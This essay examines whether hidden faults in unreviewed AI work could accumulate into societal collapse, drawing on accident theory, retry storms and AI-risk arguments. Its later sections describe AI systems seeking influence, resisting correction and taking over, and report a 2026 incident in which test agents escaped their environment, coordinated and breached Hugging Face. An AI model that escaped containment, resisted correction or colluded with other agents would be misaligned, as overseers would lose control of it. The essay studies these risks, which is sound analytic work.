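# Gradual accumulation of unnoticed AI failures as a path to systemic collapse

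## How small hidden faults could matter: the basic ideas

AI systems now write software, adjust the settings of running services, draft documents and make routine decisions, and much of this work goes into use without close review. Some of it contains small faults. Most do little harm, and people find and repair many of them. The worry is that enough faults could stay hidden in systems shared by many organisations to make a large part of a society's infrastructure fail at once and never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a broad version of this worry the "accumulative hypothesis". Most of the ideas needed to judge it predate today's AI and come from the study of industrial accidents, from nuclear engineering and from the running of large computer networks.

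### Three grades of outcome

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between outcomes of very different size.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for one severe kind of computer outage. These outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted a little over three days. One at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances for several hours.

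A disaster with recovery does damage that a restart cannot undo, such as deaths, business closures and lost savings, but the society keeps the means to rebuild and does so. The financial crisis of 2008 is an example.

Unrecoverable collapse occurs when a society loses essential systems and cannot rebuild. Its most extreme form is existential catastrophe, a term Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses to mean human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

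A collapse differs from an outage in more than duration. An outage ends because things outside the failed system still work, such as the transport that gets engineers to their desks, the power supply, and copies of the records. In a collapse, those have failed too. Even a long list of outages is therefore rather weak evidence about collapse.

### A shortened timeout

In a hypothetical case, online shops use a payments library, which is ready-made code that sends a customer's payment to a processor, the company that passes it on to the bank. The library has a timeout, which is how long the shop's software waits for an answer before sending the request again. An AI agent told to make checkout feel quicker shortens the timeout from ten seconds to two. The tests pass because the test server answers in milliseconds. Over the following months, hundreds of firms, which use a dozen different processors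 between them, install the new version, and nothing goes wrong.

The change is an understandable one, because timeouts are hard to set. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for engineers, describes choosing the length of a timeout as typically the hardest part of using one. Too long a wait ties up machines, and too short a wait can turn a slight slowdown into a complete outage, because every request starts to be retried. The guide also describes a system at Amazon with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds. It caused no regular trouble except just after engineers put new servers into service, when setting up a secure connection took longer than that. A few requests failed, which led the team to investigate and fix the fault while it was still harmless. The fault in the invented example gives no such warning, because on an ordinary day no request takes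 anything close to two seconds.

Perhaps nobody opened the change because the project accepts an agent's work automatically once the tests pass. A maintainer may instead have opened it along with forty other changes, seen one number in place of another, and approved it within a minute. Or a second AI system may have reviewed it and reported no problem. In all three cases the work is "unreviewed", meaning that it is in use and no person has checked it closely enough to find its faults.

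The debatable part of that definition is that it counts review by another AI as no review. A second model may well read code better than a tired maintainer does, but its approval adds protection only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first model's, which would have to be measured. The human side of the problem is not new. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, James Reason (1990) observed that cheap computing had left operators of power stations and chemical plants "increasingly remote from the processes that they nominally govern", with little to do for much of the time except check that readings stayed within limits.

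### Latent faults and triggers

Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, had been studying disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He distinguished active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for a long time until they combine with some local condition. The shortened timeout is a latent fault in this sense, a defect in a working system that does no visible harm until particular conditions arise. The trigger is the event or combination of events that creates those conditions.

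Reason concluded from nuclear industry data that dormant failures deserved more attention. An industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 identified 387 root causes. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, later described this idea with a model that safety professionals still use. A hazardous system has several layers of defence, each like a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move about. One hole rarely matters, but an accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. The payments library has several such layers, each with a hole. Its tests use an idle server, the maintainers' review took only a minute, and the shops tried the new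 version on a quiet Tuesday before relying on it. Each processor limits the traffic it accepts from any one shop, but not from all of them together.

Suppose one processor can clear 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. On the day of a big sale it receives 900, and for ten seconds 1,300. Those ten seconds leave a backlog of 3,000 requests, so a new request waits three seconds. Under the old timeout, customers would notice a short delay, and the backlog would clear in half a minute. Under the new one, the shops' software sends each request again after two seconds, up to three more times. Those 900 payments a second can then become 3,600 requests, and the processor uses much of its capacity to answer requests that the shops' software has already abandoned. The backlog therefore remains after the burst ends. Even 700 payments a second would produce up to 2,800 requests, and in the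 worst case the backlog starts to shrink only when payments fall below 250 a second.

Engineers call this a retry storm, the standard example of a metastable failure, which persists after its trigger has gone. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. After a burst of 20 requests a second lasting 200 seconds, the queue had still not emptied ten minutes later. In their mathematical model, a full queue drains if there are no retries. Retries also sustained more than half of the real outages that Huang and colleagues collected. In an AWS outage of December 2021, which was close to the invented case, an expansion of capacity exposed a latent software bug, and retries helped keep the system down for more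 than nine hours.

Reason also held that accumulation matters, because the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent failures in a system. The more there are, the more likely it is that some set of them will meet its trigger. The risk could rise steeply. If a hazard has a one in ten chance of finding a hole in each of four independent layers, it gets through all four one time in 10,000. If the number of holes in every layer doubles, it gets through sixteen times as often.

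The arithmetic is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds, and Reason himself pointed out gaps in the wider theory. He called the idea of dormant failures as "resident pathogens" far from a workable theory, and thought it would fail if investigators could recognise such faults only after an accident. In his later paper he was more hopeful about this, arguing that latent conditions can be found and corrected before an accident, whereas slips by people at the controls are hard to foresee.

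### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led him to write *Normal Accidents* (1984), and he summarized its argument in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012). He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on each other closely and with little slack, so a disturbance in one quickly reaches the rest. Complexity lets two or more small failures combine unexpectedly, and coupling spreads the result before anyone can step in.

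The payments case has both properties. The agent's edit tightened the coupling between shop and processor by removing eight seconds of slack. The complexity comes from how two sensible mechanisms interact. The shop retries to recover from lost requests, and the processor queues requests to absorb bursts. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to this kind of pairing, in which each component would stabilize on its own after a shock, but the way it does so destabilizes the other. In the paper's model of a retry storm, either of two modest changes removes the failure: lengthening the wait after each failed attempt, or serving original requests before retries.

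Whether a two-second timeout is a fault depends on the processors at the other end and how busy they get, which makes faults hard to count as separate objects. A careful reviewer who read only the agent's change might reasonably approve it, so human review doesn't guarantee that such faults are caught. Engineers were producing latent faults and retry storms well before AI agents wrote any code, but AI could alter the number of such changes, the attention each one gets and how widely the same change spreads.

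Perrow also defines a normal accident more strictly than the phrase suggests, as one that happens although everyone tries hard to be safe. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, and wrote that Fukushima's owner had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By that standard, a failure that follows from skipped review is probably a management failure rather than a normal accident, because more care could have prevented it. Complexity and coupling make such a failure worse.

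Perrow concluded that some systems with catastrophic potential should not exist. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accepted the two properties but rejected the pessimism. They argued that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which does increase complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. They can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause, as lifeboats do on a ship. Perrow's own preferred design, a network of separate modules in which one failure does not bring down the next, also supports this view.

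### Common-cause failures and cascades

On the day of the sale, several processors jam within the same hour because their customers all have the same timeout and the same busy day, not because one jam caused another. This is a common-cause failure. International standards reproduced in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* define it as the failure of different items from the same cause, where the failures "are not consequences of each other".

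Now suppose that one processor had enough spare capacity to survive the morning. Shoppers whose payments fail elsewhere move to the shops it serves, and the extra traffic overwhelms it by the afternoon. That processor failed because the others did, so this part of the day is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure causes more failures in systems that depend on the failed one or take over its work. Cascades can grow quickly. The Amazon Builders' Library guide describes a chain of five services ending in a database, with three tries at each layer. When the database starts to fail, the tries multiply from layer to layer, and the load on the database rises 243-fold (3⁵).

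Software is especially vulnerable to common-cause failure. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on the instruments and controls of nuclear plants, explains that engineers expected such failures in older analogue equipment to come from slow processes such as corrosion. Software does not corrode, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and testing misses a mistake if it never includes the sequence of inputs that reveals it. According to the report, a common-cause failure requires the same fault in several components and an event that triggers it. The report counts failures as simultaneous when the time between them is too short for repair.

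The two patterns call for different defences. Barriers between systems can stop a cascade, but they do nothing about a fault that is already on both sides. A cautious shop might keep a contract with a second processor, but if it reaches both through the same library, a fault in that library disables the backup too. The shop needs variety, such as a second library by different authors. Shared faults also undermine risk calculations that assume the layers fail independently. If a single cause opens a hole in all four layers at once, the chance of a hazard getting through rises from one in 10,000 towards one in ten.

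*Analyzing Metastable Failures*, written by employees of a very large cloud company, gives their view that existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures. The rare exceptions can spread to other services and affect millions of people.

### What has to hold

For the timeout to be one small part of a threat to a whole society, four things have to be true together.

1. Faults build up. AI systems and the people using them add latent faults faster than anyone removes them.
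2. The faults go unnoticed. They cause too few small failures to prompt a search, or people see the small failures and stop caring.
3. The faults are shared. Many organisations rely on the same flawed component, or on different components with the same flaw, so that one trigger reaches them all.
4. The resulting failure cannot be reversed. It also destroys or disables whatever people would need to repair it.

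The whole chain can be no more likely than its least likely link. The payments case has the second and third links, because nobody noticed the timeout and hundreds of firms had it. It lacks the first because it involves only one fault. It also lacks the fourth. By evening the processors' engineers have blocked most incoming payments, the queues have drained, and the library's maintainers have restored the ten-second timeout. The shops have lost a day's sales to an outage, but the payment system has not collapsed.

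## The case that AI harm accumulates

The payments outage ended within a day because everything around the payment system still worked. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how AI might gradually weaken those surrounding systems too. Her paper in *Philosophical Studies* begins with a split among people who worry about AI. Some fear an existential catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Others worry about what she calls social or ethical risks, such as disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. The two groups tend to treat these risks as unrelated. In a CNN interview that she cites, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said that his concerns "are different" from the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which he did not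 consider "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh argues that enough social harm from AI could become existential harm. She hypothesizes that many lower-severity disruptions build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience is a system's ability to absorb a disturbance and return to working order. She claims only that "critically significant" social harms might work this way. She compares the process to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission looks minor, and to the growth of nuclear arsenals, in which each new weapon raises the danger a little.

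### Four stages

The argument rests on systems analysis, the study of how the connected parts of a system affect one another. Kasirzadeh treats the world as a set of linked subsystems, focuses on the economic, political and military ones, and follows a disturbance through four stages.

The process begins with a perturbation, which can be small. Her examples include a bug in one AI model and a model whose designers specified its task slightly wrongly. The network then spreads the perturbation. Other systems depend on the faulty model and fail too, or corrupted data passes through training pipelines that several models share. In the compounding stage, the effect grows as it spreads. One AI system may build on another's flawed output and enlarge the mistake, or the disturbance may return to where it started and strengthen itself. Her political example is a government that increases surveillance,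 meets resistance from its citizens, and responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Finally, the system crosses a threshold and changes state abruptly, as a glass does when it shatters under increasing pressure.

These stages are realistic, but they fit harmless events as well as terrible ones. The retry storm in the payments case went through all four, from a short burst of traffic to a queue that could no longer drain by itself, and the system still recovered the same day. So the stages alone don't explain why a society would fail to recover. Kasirzadeh argues that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as impacts pile up, so each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the existing instability than to prompt a repair. The paper supports this empirical claim with a scenario rather than measurements.

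### How the path differs from a decisive event

Earlier writers on existential risk, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, mostly pictured a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this decisive path with an accumulative one in source, spread and course. The decisive catastrophe comes from one misaligned superintelligence, whereas the accumulative one comes from many AI systems, each of which causes local trouble. A superintelligence could reach every important subsystem, so its effects would spread through all of them quickly. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters, such as trading or news, and trouble spreads along whatever links connect those clusters. The decisive catastrophe runs in one direction and accelerates, because each resource the superintelligence gains makes the next easier to get. The accumulative one is slower and less regular, with partial recoveries until a trigger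 occurs.

The two hypotheses differ in what causes the catastrophe, and a gradual cause could still lead to a sudden end. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, give the example of AI systems that slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. Someone who saw only the last week might find it hard to tell which hypothesis had come true.

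### The storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household appliances, and AI-powered networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. Both democratic and authoritarian governments constantly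 monitor their citizens, and people censor themselves.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilized. Riots follow, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. The crisis exposes AI errors that had seemed minor, and the failures reach healthcare and communication networks. Governments busy with trouble at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

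Very little of this comes from AI systems making mistakes. People spread the propaganda, break into the devices, engineer the pathogens, run the surveillance, attack the grids and fight the wars. The job losses and the concentration of wealth happen when AI does what its buyers wanted. The scenario includes only two kinds of AI failure, and both make the disaster worse. Automated trading systems interact in ways that make markets unstable, and errors that used to be minor spread through essential services after the blackout. But if those systems had all worked perfectly, the scenario would still include blackouts across three continents and a series of wars.

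Kasirzadeh's definition would also allow the story to start with an accident, such as a faulty update to the software that balances the grids. But an accident would hit grids on three continents in the same hour only if they already shared the fault and the condition that sets it off. The original scenario avoids this requirement because an attacker can choose the places and the time.

The last step of the argument is also underdeveloped. Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but she does not explain why attempts to rebuild would fail. She answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could fail catastrophically, treats severe disruption and permanent catastrophe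 as separate claims, of which the first is much easier to support.

### The missing thresholds

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to use. If harm builds up through many small disruptions that interact across a whole society, perhaps nobody can track it or predict where it will lead. She answers that the complexity is an advantage. People can use a model that includes the connections between systems to identify what to monitor: how effects compound, what the early signs of instability are, and how close a system is to a critical threshold. She adds that researchers could use simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

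This answer works only if someone can say roughly where the thresholds are, and the paper gives none. In one footnote, she says that setting a threshold should involve risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating, but that evaluating thresholds is beyond the paper's scope. In another, she lists how to identify early warning signals among the open questions. She in effect answers the objection that nobody can track the accumulation by saying that people should learn to do so.

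The gap makes the hypothesis hard to test as well as hard to use. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a rising line whose zigzags represent possible local recoveries. If engineers repair a large outage within hours, a supporter can count the outage as another step upwards, and a sceptic can count the repair as proof of resilience. Without a threshold, or at least a measure of resilience taken before and after, neither can show the other to be wrong. She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may well be right, but it is a modest conclusion, because it is not evidence that either will happen.

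Supporters of the view that AI harm accumulates can reasonably reply that other fields manage risks whose tipping points they cannot locate. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, takes financial crises as the model case. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. As long as reserves stayed above a certain level, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls did no visible damage and did not lead to stricter rules. The system lost resilience, and the loss was "neither noticed nor corrected". After the crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which can be run without knowing the banking system's exact tipping point. These tests model a sudden shock and check whether banks could still meet their capital and liquidity requirements.

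Engineers could test the payments library the same way, by replaying a sale day's traffic against the new version with a processor running at its real capacity. This would expose the shortened timeout. The method is harder to extend to a whole society, because a bank has a balance sheet but there is no agreed ratio for public trust or for the soundness of the software a country runs on. Vredenburgh acknowledges that measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI still needs work.

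### Watching many sectors at once

Kasirzadeh proposes two kinds of oversight. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulating harm, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators track systemic risks. The two would operate together as tiers of one framework and build on existing institutions.

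She proposes the network because of what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Separate frameworks cover social, catastrophic and existential risks, and harms can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. The payments case has a similar gap. A consumer agency might hear about failed checkouts and a banking supervisor might see a jammed processor, but neither would have reason to check a number in a software library. To close the gap, regulators would have to share data, and they would need technical details they rarely collect, such as which software versions each firm runs. Splitting oversight by sector would not close it, because firms in different sectors use the same library.

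Even well-informed regulators may find it hard to act. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Any single decision to deploy an AI system passes this test because it adds very little risk and often a good deal of benefit. All such decisions taken together might fail it, and the principle does not specify whether to judge them individually or as a group.

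Cappelen and colleagues reply that a careful decision-maker would look further ahead and account for how each year of AI development makes the next more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology. At some point the total risk would exceed what the principle allows. They concede that it is hard in practice to tell when that has happened, which is the problem of the missing threshold again.

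### Correlated failure and gradual disempowerment

People often discuss two similar accounts alongside Kasirzadeh's. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers an alternative to the image of a malicious machine that surprises its creators. The first half describes a slow loss of direction as AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, at the expense of what people care about, such as reducing actual crime. The second half ends in a sudden breakdown.

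In that second half, society relies so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack sets it off. A few automated systems respond badly and make the disruption worse. More systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they start to fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes, which keeps the cascade going.

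This scenario is closer than the 2040 one to a collapse through AI failures, because the AI systems themselves break down and a natural disaster is enough to trigger the failures. It also explains why different systems might fail together even if they share no code, since the crisis takes all of them outside the conditions they learned from.

But Christiano's story also involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that wants influence for its own purposes will score well as long as good behaviour brings influence. Once a breakdown would be unrecoverable, such systems have more to gain from controlling what comes after it than from continuing to cooperate, so they stop behaving as intended. Christiano writes that the key difference from a normal accident is the aftermath, when people face powerful influence-seeking systems that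 they probably cannot get rid of. Ordinary faults, such as a shortened timeout, do not resist removal, so anyone who expects them to cause an unrecoverable collapse needs a different explanation of why people could not rebuild.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how harm could accumulate without any AI malfunctioning. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A state or firm that neglects people too badly therefore suffers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need goes away. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change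 also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion.

In the milder form of this future, output grows and people may even become richer while they lose their say in how the economy develops. In the severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford some necessities. Neither form requires a triggering event or a moment of failure. Fixing bugs would not help and might speed up the process, because firms have more reason to hand decisions to reliable AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore offers little support for worries about hidden faults, although both concern slow change.

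Surveys of AI risk tend to merge these ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control almost in Kasirzadeh's words, as disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event, but models it as a chain that starts with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to afford to live. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking in of present values, and enfeeblement (the loss of human abilities through dependence on AI). None of the five is a technical fault, though enfeeblement is the closest to one, because people who have lost a skill cannot step in when the machine fails.

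### What hidden faults would add

Most of the harm in these accounts is visible to the people who suffer it. The citizens of 2040 know that they have lost their jobs and that their governments are watching them. The general argument therefore depends on people failing to correct problems they can see, and critics have attacked that assumption. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all consider only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as strikes, protest and political conflict. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does say that accumulating harm weakens corrective feedback, but organised opposition plays little part in her scenario.

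A narrower version of the claim is that latent faults build up in unreviewed AI work, and people do not respond because they do not know the faults are there. Jedlička's objection has less force here, since people don't organize against a software timeout the way a union strikes over lost jobs. Hidden harm is also harder to trace to a cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper on the effects of everyday AI use, warns that "lower visibility does not establish lower significance". That is correct, but lower visibility does not establish higher significance either, and defending the narrower claim requires showing several things that the general claim does not.

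The hidden-fault version of the argument needs its own account of how resilience declines. In the general version, each disruption does damage and leaves society weaker for the next, but a dormant fault does no such damage. Kasirzadeh's two comparisons illustrate the difference. Greenhouse gases warm the planet as they accumulate, while hidden faults are like stored warheads, which destroy nothing until someone launches them. Surveys of trust or employment would not detect these faults, and a society could look healthy while they accumulated. Evidence that AI is eroding institutions therefore doesn't show that latent faults are multiplying, which someone would have to establish by counting the faults or at least sampling them.

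Anyone making this case must also explain why a large stock of faults would go unnoticed. In the earlier example of four independent layers, a hazard got through all of them one time in 10,000. Exactly three layers would fail, leaving one to prevent the accident, 36 times in 10,000 (4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036). Doubling the holes in every layer would raise these near misses to 256 in 10,000. So as long as the layers are independent, a growing stock of faults produces a growing number of warnings, and far more warnings than accidents.

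Those warnings could still fail. If one cause opens a hole in all four layers at once, there are no near misses to notice. Spare capacity can hide trouble, as borrowing between banks did. People may see the near misses and stop caring about them. Or they may repair each small failure so efficiently that nobody looks for a pattern. Christiano writes that a society good at "nipping small failures in the bud" might get no medium-sized warnings. Each of these is plausible in some systems, but the narrower claim needs at least one of them to hold across the systems a society cannot do without, for long enough that the stock becomes dangerous.

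Finally, the faults have to determine whether society recovers or collapses. In the 2040 scenario, they add to a disaster that an attack, a market crash and a war would have caused anyway. A stronger case would compare two societies that suffer the same shock and explain why the one with few hidden faults could rebuild and the one with many could not.

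## The case that catastrophe needs a decisive event

Writers who expect AI catastrophe to be decisive can explain directly why people would fail to rebuild. In their scenario, a capable AI system would be working to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002, in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it "goals that lead it to annihilate humankind".

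Two claims support this picture. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence doesn't limit its ultimate goals, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals share many intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hostility toward people, it would have reason to harm them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material for more paperclips.

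Toby Ord makes decisiveness part of the definition. He uses "catastrophe" in what he calls its usual sense, a "single decisive event", and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in total. But a definition can't establish how AI would cause harm. Bostrom's 2002 definition, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Ord's, requires only an adverse outcome that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A long decline could meet that definition. Even Ord's "point where we failed" might be an ordinary day when a decline became irreversible and nobody noticed. The decisive hypothesis therefore needs arguments about causes, and its supporters have some good ones.

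### Faults do not plan

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the argument most relevant to hidden faults. He focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

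A power-seeking AI system may have reason to resist correction. Carlsmith writes that a system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. With such a system, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem before it reaches an existential ...".

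The retry storm in the payments case was easy to fight in this sense, because it did not shift to another route when engineers blocked traffic, and nothing undid the maintainers' repair. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to active opponents because they spread by copying themselves, but they too lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind.

An agent can also choose when things fail. Suppose a country depends on five essential systems (power, water, payments, communications and hospitals), and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, all five systems will fail on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years, but an agent with access to all of them could make that happen on a day it chose.

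The assumption of independence fails if the systems share a fault. If all five run the same flawed component, and the condition that triggers the flaw occurs on one day in 100,000, they fail together about once in 270 years with no agent involved. A date-dependent flaw is the simplest example, since every copy of the software reaches the date at the same moment.

So faults can coincide without a planner, which makes the half of the argument about coordination weaker than it looks. The half about resistance is stronger. Shared systems even make repair easier, because once repairers find a common fault, one patch can fix every copy. An intelligent opponent, unlike an accidental fault, would respond to the patch.

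### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most extreme version of the view that catastrophe needs a decisive event. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

Much of their case concerns learning from failure. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but no one could study a catastrophe that killed everyone. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can watch them misbehave and fix what went wrong. Once a system is strong enough, the first loss of control may leave no one able to correct it, so safety measures that people developed on weaker systems have to work the first time they are used on a stronger one. Gradual progress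 doesn't remove this difficulty, because even if AI ability rises smoothly, at some point it becomes enough to overpower humanity.

This argument also gives a reason to dismiss slow accumulation. People can study the failures they survive, and they tend to fix what has hurt them. Over time, these fixes remove the survivable dangers and leave the ones that would give people no chance to recover and try again.

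A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last two are connected because the condition of societies' infrastructure by then could affect whether a takeover succeeds.

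Someone who expects accumulation can accept that people repair the faults they notice and still expect many unrepaired faults, because repair takes time. Suppose AI systems add 100 dangerous faults a month to a country's software, and people find and fix each one after six months on average. About 600 faults are then present at any time (100 × 6). If the AI systems begin to add 300 a month and repair takes as long as before, the total settles at about 1,800, even though every fault is eventually fixed. If people can fix only 200 a month, the total grows by 100 a month.

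Vredenburgh doubts that accidents will always prompt correction. She is commenting on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list a ban among four ways humanity might survive powerful AI and think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring one about. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks but less so for some accumulating ones, because a system can lose resilience, as the banks did before 2008, without an accident alarming enough to change the rules.

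Even for decisive risks, she is uneasy about what she calls the "deploy and hope for accidents" strategy. The accident would have to be severe enough to prompt a ban but not so severe that it was itself the catastrophe. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would also be using the accident's victims as a means to protect everyone else.

The argument about second attempts also creates a problem for the people who make it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that lessons from weak AI reliably carry over to strong AI. If they are right to be so cautious, lessons from small outages may not carry over to an enormous one either. For example, engineers who have restarted a payment processor a hundred times have probably always had electricity when they did it, which they might not have in a much larger outage.

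Both sides can cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 700 agents coordinated towards goals that none could have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier and let the testing continue. The company admitted that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

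The incident covered in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) does not strongly support either side. Those who think catastrophe needs a decisive event give most weight to the agents' coordination, since ordinary bugs do not coordinate. Those who think it can accumulate gradually can point to the warnings that people saw and let pass. The immediate consequences were limited, as Booth noted, although similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), even count the incident as support for their view that such behaviour becomes public well before it can do serious harm. The incident is weak evidence about hidden faults in particular, because the agents were pursuing a goal and the early signs were not hidden.

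### How much time is left

Kasirzadeh set her storm in 2040. If AI surpasses the best human researchers long before then, slow erosion may not have time to matter.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

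A report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

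They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Simple extrapolations, for example from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model also accounts for automated research speeding up further research. Its median date was February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, and later when they also required the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026.

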